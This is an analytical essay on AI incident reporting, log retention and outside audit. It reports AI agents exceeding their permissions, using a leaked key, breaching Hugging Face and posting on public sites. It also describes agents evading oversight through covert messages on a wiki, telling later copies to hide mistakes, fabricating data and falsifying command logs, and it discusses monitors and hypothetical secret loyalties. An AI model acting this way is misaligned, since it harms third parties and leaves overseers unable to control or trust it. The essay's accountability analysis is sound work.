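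OpenAI published six reports along with the framework:

| Task or setting | What the models did |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model summarising its work so that it could continue later | Added instructions to ignore developers' messages, among others; OpenAI found 27 such summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in training | Used its summaries to tell its later self to hide mistakes, and in one case proposed inventing missing historical data |
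| A question about earnings in a Californian county | Used an access key that someone had exposed on GitHub, then made up the figures when it could not get them |
| Two questions that seemed to need a citation or an image search | Uploaded files to public websites without asking the user |
| Separate training runs | Used Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package service, to exchange requests and answers |
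| Several agents filling in one workbook | Uploaded it to a public site to share it, despite instructions to use only local files |

These reports contain useful detail about causes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian account, says that a badly configured file system contributed to the workbook case by preventing the agents from opening one another's local files. OpenAI fixed the file system and later turned off live internet access during training. Another developer could check its own systems for the same fault, which is the kind of lesson ASRS has tried to spread among airlines.

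The reports also show how late incidents can be discovered. OpenAI took ten days to find the case with the exposed key, and about three weeks to find the first of the 27 incidents with altered summaries, which dates from 18 July. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of the uploads made for a citation to October 2025, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives its discovery date as 25 May 2026, seven months later. OpenAI then took almost four more months to publish it. If the case had qualified for either of the faster tracks, the new deadlines would have cut the delay in publication to a few weeks at most. They would not have sped up discovery, because the process starts only when somebody flags a case.

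OpenAI warns that the six reports describe individual instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI also told reporters that the reports are not a full account of known cases and do not reflect the full range of severity. Another six reports next year would therefore not show that the models were misbehaving as often or as severely as before.

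One of the six does include a rate. Mediafax reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected instructions to conceal problems in 2.15% of the summaries it checked from GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, a later model. These figures could be wrong if the monitor missed many cases, or missed more with one model than with the other. But they come from a defined set of summaries, so the eightfold fall is better evidence about the models than selected stories, however many there are. A company whose monitor already checks a known set of records can publish a rate like this next to each incident report.

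### The wiki that outsiders found

OpenAI had promised the framework after someone else disclosed an embarrassing incident involving its agents. From May 2026, the agents had been leaving messages on DseWiki, a dormant German-language site for programmers that anyone could edit. They exchanged answers to timed tests, ways around OpenAI's restrictions and advice on hiding their activity. When the site's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

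A group including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They published their findings on 4 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* reports that they counted more than 15,000 edits, while The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* gives a figure of roughly 18,000.

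The researchers had to work out who was responsible. The messages came from users who called themselves agents and worked far faster than people, on the kind of technical questions that companies use to test models. About half had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and recorded repeated visits to the site by OpenAI employees afterwards. Each clue alone was weak, since anyone can choose a username and many companies rent Microsoft's computers, but together they made a good case that OpenAI was responsible, which the company later confirmed.

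By then OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, according to people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said staff who wanted a wider investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It said it had not disclosed the episode because it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

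This distinction has some merit. The agents had not stolen data from the wiki, and most of their posts were more like spam than a break-in, although one security researcher considered their tampering with the site an attempted hack. The Next Web points out that the European code OpenAI signed also has no obvious category for such an event. SAFE's draft might not cover it either, because it is unclear whether an agent "accesses a system without authorisation" when its developer has forbidden it to post but the website lets anyone do so. However the event is classified, the site's operator spent hours cleaning up.

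After the researchers published, other people used their data to look for more activity. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had an AI agent search the web for the same odd names and phrases, and within hours it found new sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that a group of volunteers traced likely activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high-school chemistry class, but that most of the finds were small and many had not been independently confirmed.

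Satter and Seetharaman compared six sets of findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. The investigators used different methods, such as matching strings of text, matching usernames, or looking for the same obscure questions about cancer rates in Iowa. One counted 18 new sites and another 23, but all those the reporters interviewed agreed there were more than ten. Von Arx called every estimate incomplete. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him.

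Public traces exposed the incident but did not fully explain it. According to the researchers' report, quoted in Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, the agents' written reasoning "would likely provide much more evidence" about their motives and strategy. Only OpenAI had that reasoning, and it was also best placed to list all the sites, since it could search its own agents' outgoing connections while the volunteers had to guess where to look.

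Under the September framework, an employee who knew about the wiki could have flagged it, which would at least have left a request for the company to answer. But because the wiki belonged to a third party, the case would probably have been put on the track with no deadline. The six reports mention the message board inside OpenAI's own package service but not the one on DseWiki.

### One report for many recipients

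DseWiki's moderator noticed the agents in June, more than two months before the researchers did, and might not have known whom to tell. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they were hard to locate, required different information and did not pass reports to one another. Someone who finds a trick that defeats several companies' models might spend a day or more filling in a form for each company. Many people post the trick on social media instead.

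Zhu and colleagues released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form, on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. It accepts flaws and incidents of any kind, so reporters do not have to know which category applies. The first few answers determine which other questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can fill in up to 30. The form then suggests developers, security agencies and public incident databases that might need the report, and the reporter chooses among them. It asks early about child sexual abuse material, which is illegal to possess, so that it can direct people to the authorities before they upload any.

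A common format could make incidents easier to count as well as to report. If a developer and two databases all receive the same report, software can more easily recognise it as one event when all three use the same questions. Someone would still need to match separate reports from several witnesses.

When FLARE-AI was released, it was a working demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. It also depends on someone outside the company noticing the problem, as DseWiki's moderator did.

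### Should sharing and reporting be separate?

The companies that build the most advanced models already exchange some information privately. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, members signed an agreement to share details of vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their monitoring or testing.

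The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary information sharing should stay separate from formal incident reporting. It describes *information sharing* as continuous, multidirectional and dependent on trust. *Incident reporting*, as it uses the term, is generally compulsory and goes one way, usually to a government body, after an event that meets a set definition. A company will tell its peers less if what it says could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum also worries that broad definitions would send regulators too many trivial reports, and that short deadlines would produce unreliable ones. It would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary sharing.

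ASRS supports part of this argument. The FAA moved the reports to NASA because it thought that mixing learning with enforcement would discourage people from reporting. But aviation separates the two by restricting how the FAA can use a report. The underlying event can still be investigated, and other duties to report it still apply. Similarly, if an AI company told its peers about a break-in, what it said to them could be protected, but it would still have to report the break-in itself.

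The Forum's proposal would let companies go further and keep events below the official threshold among themselves. OpenAI treated the wiki as an event of this kind. Through a private exchange, other developers might have learned to check their agents for similar behaviour, but Leitner would have learned nothing. The Forum says that its first year of sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief does not identify any of those improvements, so outsiders can't judge what the exchange has achieved. The Forum's members would also have fewer compulsory reports to file, so where they would set the threshold deserves close scrutiny.

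### More candour, from people who choose what to report

Confidentiality probably does make people more candid. Pilots have an obvious reason to hide mistakes that could lose them their licences. ASRS removes much of that reason, and the FAA gives up little because it would never have heard about many of these mistakes otherwise. But we can't tell from the aviation rules how much of the effect comes from confidentiality and how much from the waiver of penalties. If AI companies fear lawsuits more than bad publicity, SAFE's promise of confidentiality may achieve little without some legal protection.

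The waiver is valuable to pilots only because someone else might report them. A controller may have seen the aircraft stray, and the stamped strip is useful if the FAA calls. An AI developer often faces no such risk when it uses AI internally. Outsiders took about three months to notice the traces on DseWiki, even though they were public, and a blocked login leaves no trace outside the company. NDTV reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after other people had made them public, including a recent intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages. Voluntary reports are therefore likely to be most complete where outsiders are best able to detect incidents themselves and least need the reports.

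Who can file a report also matters. ASRS accepts separate reports from everyone involved, so one person's silence doesn't keep an event out. Suppose five people see a near miss and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If only their employer can file, and is just as reluctant, the chance is 20%. The real advantage would be smaller because colleagues influence one another, but it still supports letting employees report directly to an outside body. SAFE's draft puts the duty to report on member organisations, and OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise a case but keeps the decision inside the company.

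Direct reports would be harder to anonymise than those from pilots. A captain who reports to NASA is one of thousands, but only a few people may have used a particular unreleased model, and few companies build such models. The outside body could wait until it had several similar reports and publish them together, but that would delay the warning to other companies.

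## Which records must be kept or disclosed without anyone's consent?

Under voluntary schemes, a company decides whether to disclose an incident, and the law overrides that choice in only a few cases. No US federal law clearly requires a developer to report that its agents broke into someone else's systems (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). State and European laws require reports of some incidents, mostly those that cause serious harm. Courts can demand far more, including transcripts that have nothing to do with an incident.

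### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets the duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
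|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Reportable events | "Critical safety incidents", most of which require injury, death or enormous damage | Essentially the same | "Serious incidents", such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
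| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | The code covers its risks; lawyers disagree about incidents before release |
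| Confidentiality | Reports are exempt from public-records requests | Largely follows California | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Keeping logs | No set period | No set period | Five years under the code, for information gathered about a serious incident |

None of these regimes requires a developer to keep every transcript. The code's five-year retention rule helps only if the company recognises an incident while it still has the evidence.

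The state laws also require reports to contain little more than the date and a brief summary, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Even if Ines's session had led to a reportable incident, California would not automatically have received the transcript.

All three regimes also require developers to assess the risks of internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single report that would satisfy all of them. A company would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that doing so was safe. It could publish most of the indicators in a summary, but would give those about insider threats to regulators in confidence. A regulator could learn from such a report how the company's firewalls and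 monitors are supposed to work, which is useful, but not what happened in a particular session.

In California, developers send confidential summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services rather than disclosing them to the public. Legislators removed the assessments from the bill's disclosure requirements, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Other amendments limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from passing on what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government is better placed to act on a threat to national security. They also warn that a company may do fewer or weaker assessments if the law makes it share them without setting a minimum standard.

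### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, and nobody has shown that the breach caused harm on anything like the necessary scale. The fourth requires a model to use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and it must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

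In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that OpenAI's agents might have met the first two conditions. ExploitGym tested whether models could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive OpenAI and attack a real company. The risk of catastrophe was harder to establish because the breach injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

State officials reached a firmer conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

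The hearing took place 16 days before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports. The investigators found that agents had falsified records of their own commands, which makes it much easier to argue that deception occurred but does not settle whether the risk of catastrophe had increased. Under SB 53, a company may need to investigate an incident thoroughly before it can tell whether it has to report it. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting should produce this information rather than require it beforehand.

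Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a threshold this high, a regulator that receives no reports can't easily tell whether the industry is safe or companies are failing to report incidents. OpenAI has since called for a stronger law.

### What the EU heard

At the end of July, European Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them privately about their agents' break-ins before announcing them (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had also filed an incident report about DseWiki, but would not say when it arrived (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)). Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported the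 incident promptly.

The EU AI Act may not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident. European Commission guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. If the courts agree, a developer testing an unreleased model would have to report some escapes, but not escape attempts that its firewall stopped.

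By October the AI Office had decided that the companies' voluntary accounts were inadequate. It asked both companies for details of their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Commission has not found any breach of the Act, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes such requests as a preliminary step, though some outlets call this an investigation. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. For an auditor, the power to request information may be more useful than the duty to report incidents, because the Commission can use it to check a developer's compliance without waiting for a serious incident.

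### The White House's demand and the voluntary practices

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed more unintended actions by its models. During testing, one model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's live website after a practice version failed to load. Another had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the Trump administration responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

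The demand came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump had just created. (The administration now calls AI "super intelligence".) The task force's statement called immediate notification a national security duty and "not optional", but RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that it specified no penalties.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force gave Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, the job of building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. It did not discuss new laws or rules. It has until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Its chair, Jay Clayton, said on 17 October that mandatory reporting was under consideration, according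 to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. In November Michael told the task force about progress on national reporting standards (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). For now, developers are under strong political pressure to report, but no federal statute defines what they must report.

On 16 October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published much more precise advice. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if this affects nobody outside the company. A *control near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably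 foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so.

These definitions are far broader than SB 53's. They would probably cover the agents' posts on DseWiki, since one of the examples is unauthorised communication with outsiders. The blocked login in Ines's session would be at least a near miss. However, the agencies treat actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions as "instructed", so the same login attempt would fall outside the definition if someone had planted text in the clinics' complaint telling the agent to log in.

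The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what the practices ask of a company's records:

- Keep time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning.
- Make sure that agents can't reach or interfere with the logs.
- When investigating an incident, preserve the model's weights, saved versions from training, the test environment, network logs and any actions that safeguards rejected, as far as the investigation needs them.
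- Have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from a different family.
- Share timelines and transcripts with the affected parties' own responders.

Including rejected actions is especially useful for near misses like the blocked login. Sharing transcripts is harder to reconcile with privacy. If the agent had got into the clinics' server, their responders would need to see its commands but not Ines's remarks about her manager.

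Companies should make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about other control incidents and near misses. NIST plans to study how logging needs to change for AI, which may lead it to update its general guidance on managing logs (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*).

### GovAI's seven recommendations

A month before the federal practices appeared, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argued that the state and European rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents, or outsiders to investigate them. It recommends that policymakers:

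1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers;
5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

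Reporting *near misses* would warn regulators before anyone was hurt, but could overwhelm them with trivial reports, as the Frontier Model Forum fears. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could report less urgent events periodically, in anonymised and combined form. For example, a developer might send a quarterly count of blocked logins, with short descriptions of the most worrying attempts. The regulator would then see any rise in attempts without receiving anyone's transcript, but could check the count only if the developer had kept the underlying records.

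*Data preservation* supports most of the other recommendations. The Next Web reported that 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face breach, but that demand could protect only what still existed. A standing rule would apply before anyone knew there was something to investigate. It could require companies to record certain facts about every session, such as the model version, the account, the tool calls and any blocked actions, and to keep them longer than full transcripts. It would also help a company that deleted old data on schedule show that it wasn't hiding anything.

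Better *attribution* would have saved time for both Hugging Face and the researchers who traced the messages on DseWiki. Agents could attach a signed label to their requests so that websites could verify which company sent them. The label should identify the developer and carry a random code that only the developer could match to an employee. The code should change each session, because a permanent one would let websites track engineers like Ines.

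An agent that has escaped its controls may not attach the label, or may remove it, so developers would also have to keep records of their agents' outgoing connections. A victim could then send a developer an address and a time and ask whether the traffic came from its agents. The receiving system's own log also matters. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, advises treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim, not evidence.

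*Safe harbours* address a legal risk that grows as incident reports improve. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed and when engineers knew about it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. The National Law Review advises companies to consider having their lawyers direct investigations so that the findings stay legally privileged. That is prudent for the company, but it could keep the most informative document from everyone else.

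In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report them (Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*). But state prosecutors and private plaintiffs wouldn't have to follow a federal agency's policy, and California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach. A well-designed safe harbour would bind prosecutors and plaintiffs too, but would protect only the report and not the incident, so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for an incident by reporting it.

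### The court orders for ChatGPT conversations

The copyright cases against OpenAI show how far a court can reach into stored records. The New York Times sued in 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases, alleging that OpenAI trained its models on their work without permission. They asked for users' conversations to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced that work.

In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. At the time, OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The order covered most consumer accounts, but not business customers whose contracts meant that OpenAI stored nothing. A user tried to intervene on privacy grounds but failed. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted conversations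 ended that September, but it still had to keep what it had already saved.

The next dispute was about who could read the logs. OpenAI had prepared a sample of 20 million conversations from late 2022 to late 2024, and proposed to search it and hand over only the relevant ones. It argued that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order. Stein reasoned that users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, unlike people whose calls investigators had secretly recorded.

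The court limited the intrusion. The twenty million conversations are a small share of the tens of billions OpenAI held, and a protective order restricts what the plaintiffs' lawyers may do with them. But someone who asked ChatGPT about an illness in 2023 had not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the conversation, even without a name attached.

A court could also demand internal transcripts in a former employee's lawsuit, a customer's claim or a state investigation. Ines's refusal to share her transcript with a research centre would not stop a judge from ordering its disclosure. If she agreed to share it, the centre could be subpoenaed for it too. Encryption gives little protection when the company has the key, because a court can order the company to decrypt the data.

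### How long to keep transcripts

The surest way to protect a transcript from a court order is to have deleted it before any dispute arose, but this also destroys the evidence that an auditor may need. Several recent incidents came to light only after long delays:

| Incident | Time until the developer found it | Would a 30-day log still hold it? | Would a 90-day log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model's altered summary | About 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
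| Claude's false homicide tip | 72 days | No | Yes |
| Claude's first visa applications | About 4 months | No | No |
| OpenAI agent's upload of a file for a citation | About 7 months | No | No |

These cases are a reason to keep at least some records for a year or more. A developer could keep the facts about every session that long, including blocked connections and the addresses its agents contacted, and delete most full transcripts sooner. It would keep anything a monitor flagged until someone had reviewed it. The developer could then show that an old visa application came from its agent, but might no longer be able to find out why the agent had sent it.

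Removing sensitive material early would make longer retention less dangerous. If software replaced the patients' appointments soon after Ines's session, neither an auditor nor a court could later obtain them from that copy. The developer would have to log each replacement. It would also have to suspend both replacement and deletion as soon as it expected a lawsuit or an investigation, because destroying evidence then could bring separate penalties. It should therefore choose its retention periods before an incident, when it doesn't know which records will embarrass it.

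## How much accountability is lost when sharing is optional or limited?

Keeping records for longer helps an auditor only if the developer lets the auditor use them, and the law requires that in only a few cases. How much accountability is lost when the developer limits access depends on what the auditor wants to know. A developer can prove that nobody has edited last month's log by publishing a few short values and revealing some entries. To show why its agents attacked somebody, though, it has to let an outsider read what the agents wrote.

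The table shows how the designs from earlier sections compare on five questions, assuming company participation is voluntary. "Partly" means the answer holds only under certain conditions.

| Design | How often does it happen? | Has anyone altered the record? | Whose agent did it? | Did a senior insider misuse a model? | Is the company's explanation true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary incident reports | No | No | Partly | No | No |
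| Transcripts shared by consent | No | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Log with published roots | No | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Summaries and noisy counts | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Totals pooled across companies | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Approved questions put to the records | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Sealed reports | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Outsiders working inside the company | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

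Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because people are least likely to share the cases that embarrass them. OpenAI launched its reporting framework in September 2026 with six cases. In November California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Readers could not have estimated that number from OpenAI's six cases, which the company had said were not a full account. The 80 are allegations, however, and may rest on a different definition.

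Noisy counts and pooled totals do better because they can cover every session in a defined set. But a developer that publishes by choice can skip a bad quarter or decline to count what an auditor wants to know. The auditor can treat a refusal as evidence, but it is weaker evidence when many innocent developers also refuse. Suppose one developer in ten has something to hide and always refuses, and half of the others refuse to protect their trade secrets. Only 18% of refusals then come from developers with something to hide. If a safer way of sharing reassured the others, so that only 5% of them refused, that share would rise to 69%.

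Beers and Toner (2025) argue in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that privacy-preserving audit tools have already taken away companies' best excuses for turning researchers down. That is fair for questions that counts can answer, but too strong for questions that require whole transcripts.

An auditor can use a published root to check whether anyone has altered a log since publication, and a developer can't edit a sealed report that an outside body holds. Summaries and totals can't be checked this way. The Hugging Face investigation shows why the date of publication matters. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, but by the 19th agents had administrator permissions on the computers that ran it, so they could have changed entries before OpenAI made the copy. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely but could not rule it out. If a root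 had been published on the 13th, the last day they studied, they could have checked whether that week's entries had changed since.

They also tested whether their records were complete by picking 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. An auditor with only roots and counts could not have run this test, because it compares the contents of two sets of records.

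A victim trying to find out whose agent attacked it may get no answer from developers, who can decline to answer or may not know. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Working inside OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on the company's unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

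### When an insider controls the records

Requiring consent protects Ines from a manager who wants to read her complaints. But if sharing the company's records also required the company's consent, her chief executive could avoid scrutiny by refusing to share them.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines the most serious version of this problem, in which a small group uses AI to seize a country. The AI in its scenarios surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. The paper names leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters. A company's leader might use a model without its safeguards, or keep its best abilities from everyone else. The leader might also give the model a *secret loyalty* by training it to advance one person's interests while it appears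 to serve others. The model could then pass this loyalty on to the next model it helps to build. These scenarios are hypothetical, but an executive could use the same powers for smaller abuses, such as spying on employees or a rival.

Forethought wants companies to log internal use and look for patterns across many sessions, since a single request may seem innocent. Reviewers should know each user's role, because a security engineer has reasons to hunt for software flaws that a finance director doesn't. An executive could interfere at every stage:

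| Stage | What the executive could do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Demand a model without safeguards | Require approval from several people, including someone the executive can't dismiss |
| Recording | Keep a session out of the log | Offer the model only through a system that records every use |
| Storage | Delete or edit the entry later | Send log roots to outsiders every day |
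| Review | Choose the reviewers, or use AI reviewers with a secret loyalty | Have reviewers report to the board or an outside body |
| Disclosure | Refuse to share, or call the evidence a trade secret | Let auditors see the full record and judge each redaction |

Several privacy protections would help the executive hide the misuse. Differential privacy that covers each person hides a powerful person as thoroughly as it hides Ines. Sealed reports would expose the misuse only if a colleague filed one and the executive had not chosen the keyholders.

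Forethought also suggests hashing a model's weights immediately after training and keeping the hash in several safe places. People could then check that nobody had tampered with the model since, but not whether someone had inserted a loyalty during training. To look for that, auditors would need the training data, the code and its change history, and the model's internal workings. Forethought suggests making insertion harder by dividing development among separate teams and having several people review all the code.

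Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that a leader acting alone can't drop a condition in a government contract, that cheap and well-justified measures are harder to remove, and that some people might seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. These arguments are stronger for safeguards that involve outsiders than for a log that the executive's own staff maintain.

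The people with the most power over a company's models should therefore have the least say over whether outsiders can see how they use those models. A developer could let Ines refuse to share an ordinary session, but automatically notify a board member and an outside auditor whenever anyone used an unrestricted model. Forethought proposes going further in the most sensitive settings, by telling many employees, government officials, legislators from all major parties and independent experts who is using AI, for what, and with how much computing power. It also proposes setting up models to alert outsiders if someone asks for help with a coup, and protecting human whistleblowers in case other measures fail.

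### Outsiders who work inside the company

An outsider based at the company can read details that a count leaves out and ask staff about anything odd. This is the best available way to test a company's explanation, but so far the company has set the terms of this access.

OpenAI chose the dates and the seven questions for the Hugging Face investigation by Wijk and colleagues. It planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to resolve doubts about the data. They received the fullest set of transcripts only on the last visit. They could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They examined neither OpenAI's handling of the breach nor the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. At least one model of the newer Astra class took part in that attack, according to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*.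 OpenAI published its own account on the same day as the investigators' report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the lengths as 37 pages for OpenAI's account and 91 for the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's account in advance and did not test its claims, which was outside their scope.

Three later announcements describe different terms:

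| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI's four assessors | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 22 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Scope | Stress test of internal monitoring | A separate topic for each assessor | Models, safety practices and risk management |
| Access | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Selected models, data, documents and staff | Tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams |
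| People and duration | One researcher from each, 21 July to 11 August | Varies; Apollo Research has six people for four months | Six people, from October |
| Redaction | OpenAI could redact the public summary | Varies; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its findings | Limited categories, which METR may describe and dispute |

CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* reports that, during the monitoring pilot at OpenAI, the company escorted both researchers and gave them devices that never left the building. The researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. According to CNA, the pilot also estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Outsiders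 could not have worked this out from the log's roots.

The November assessments are longer, but the terms, which thezvi quotes, give each one a narrow subject. Apollo will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

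OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of that, since the assessors can't use the company's internal chat and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of a team and chooses which staff the team may interview. A company that chooses the interviewees can influence what assessors find, even if it redacts nothing.

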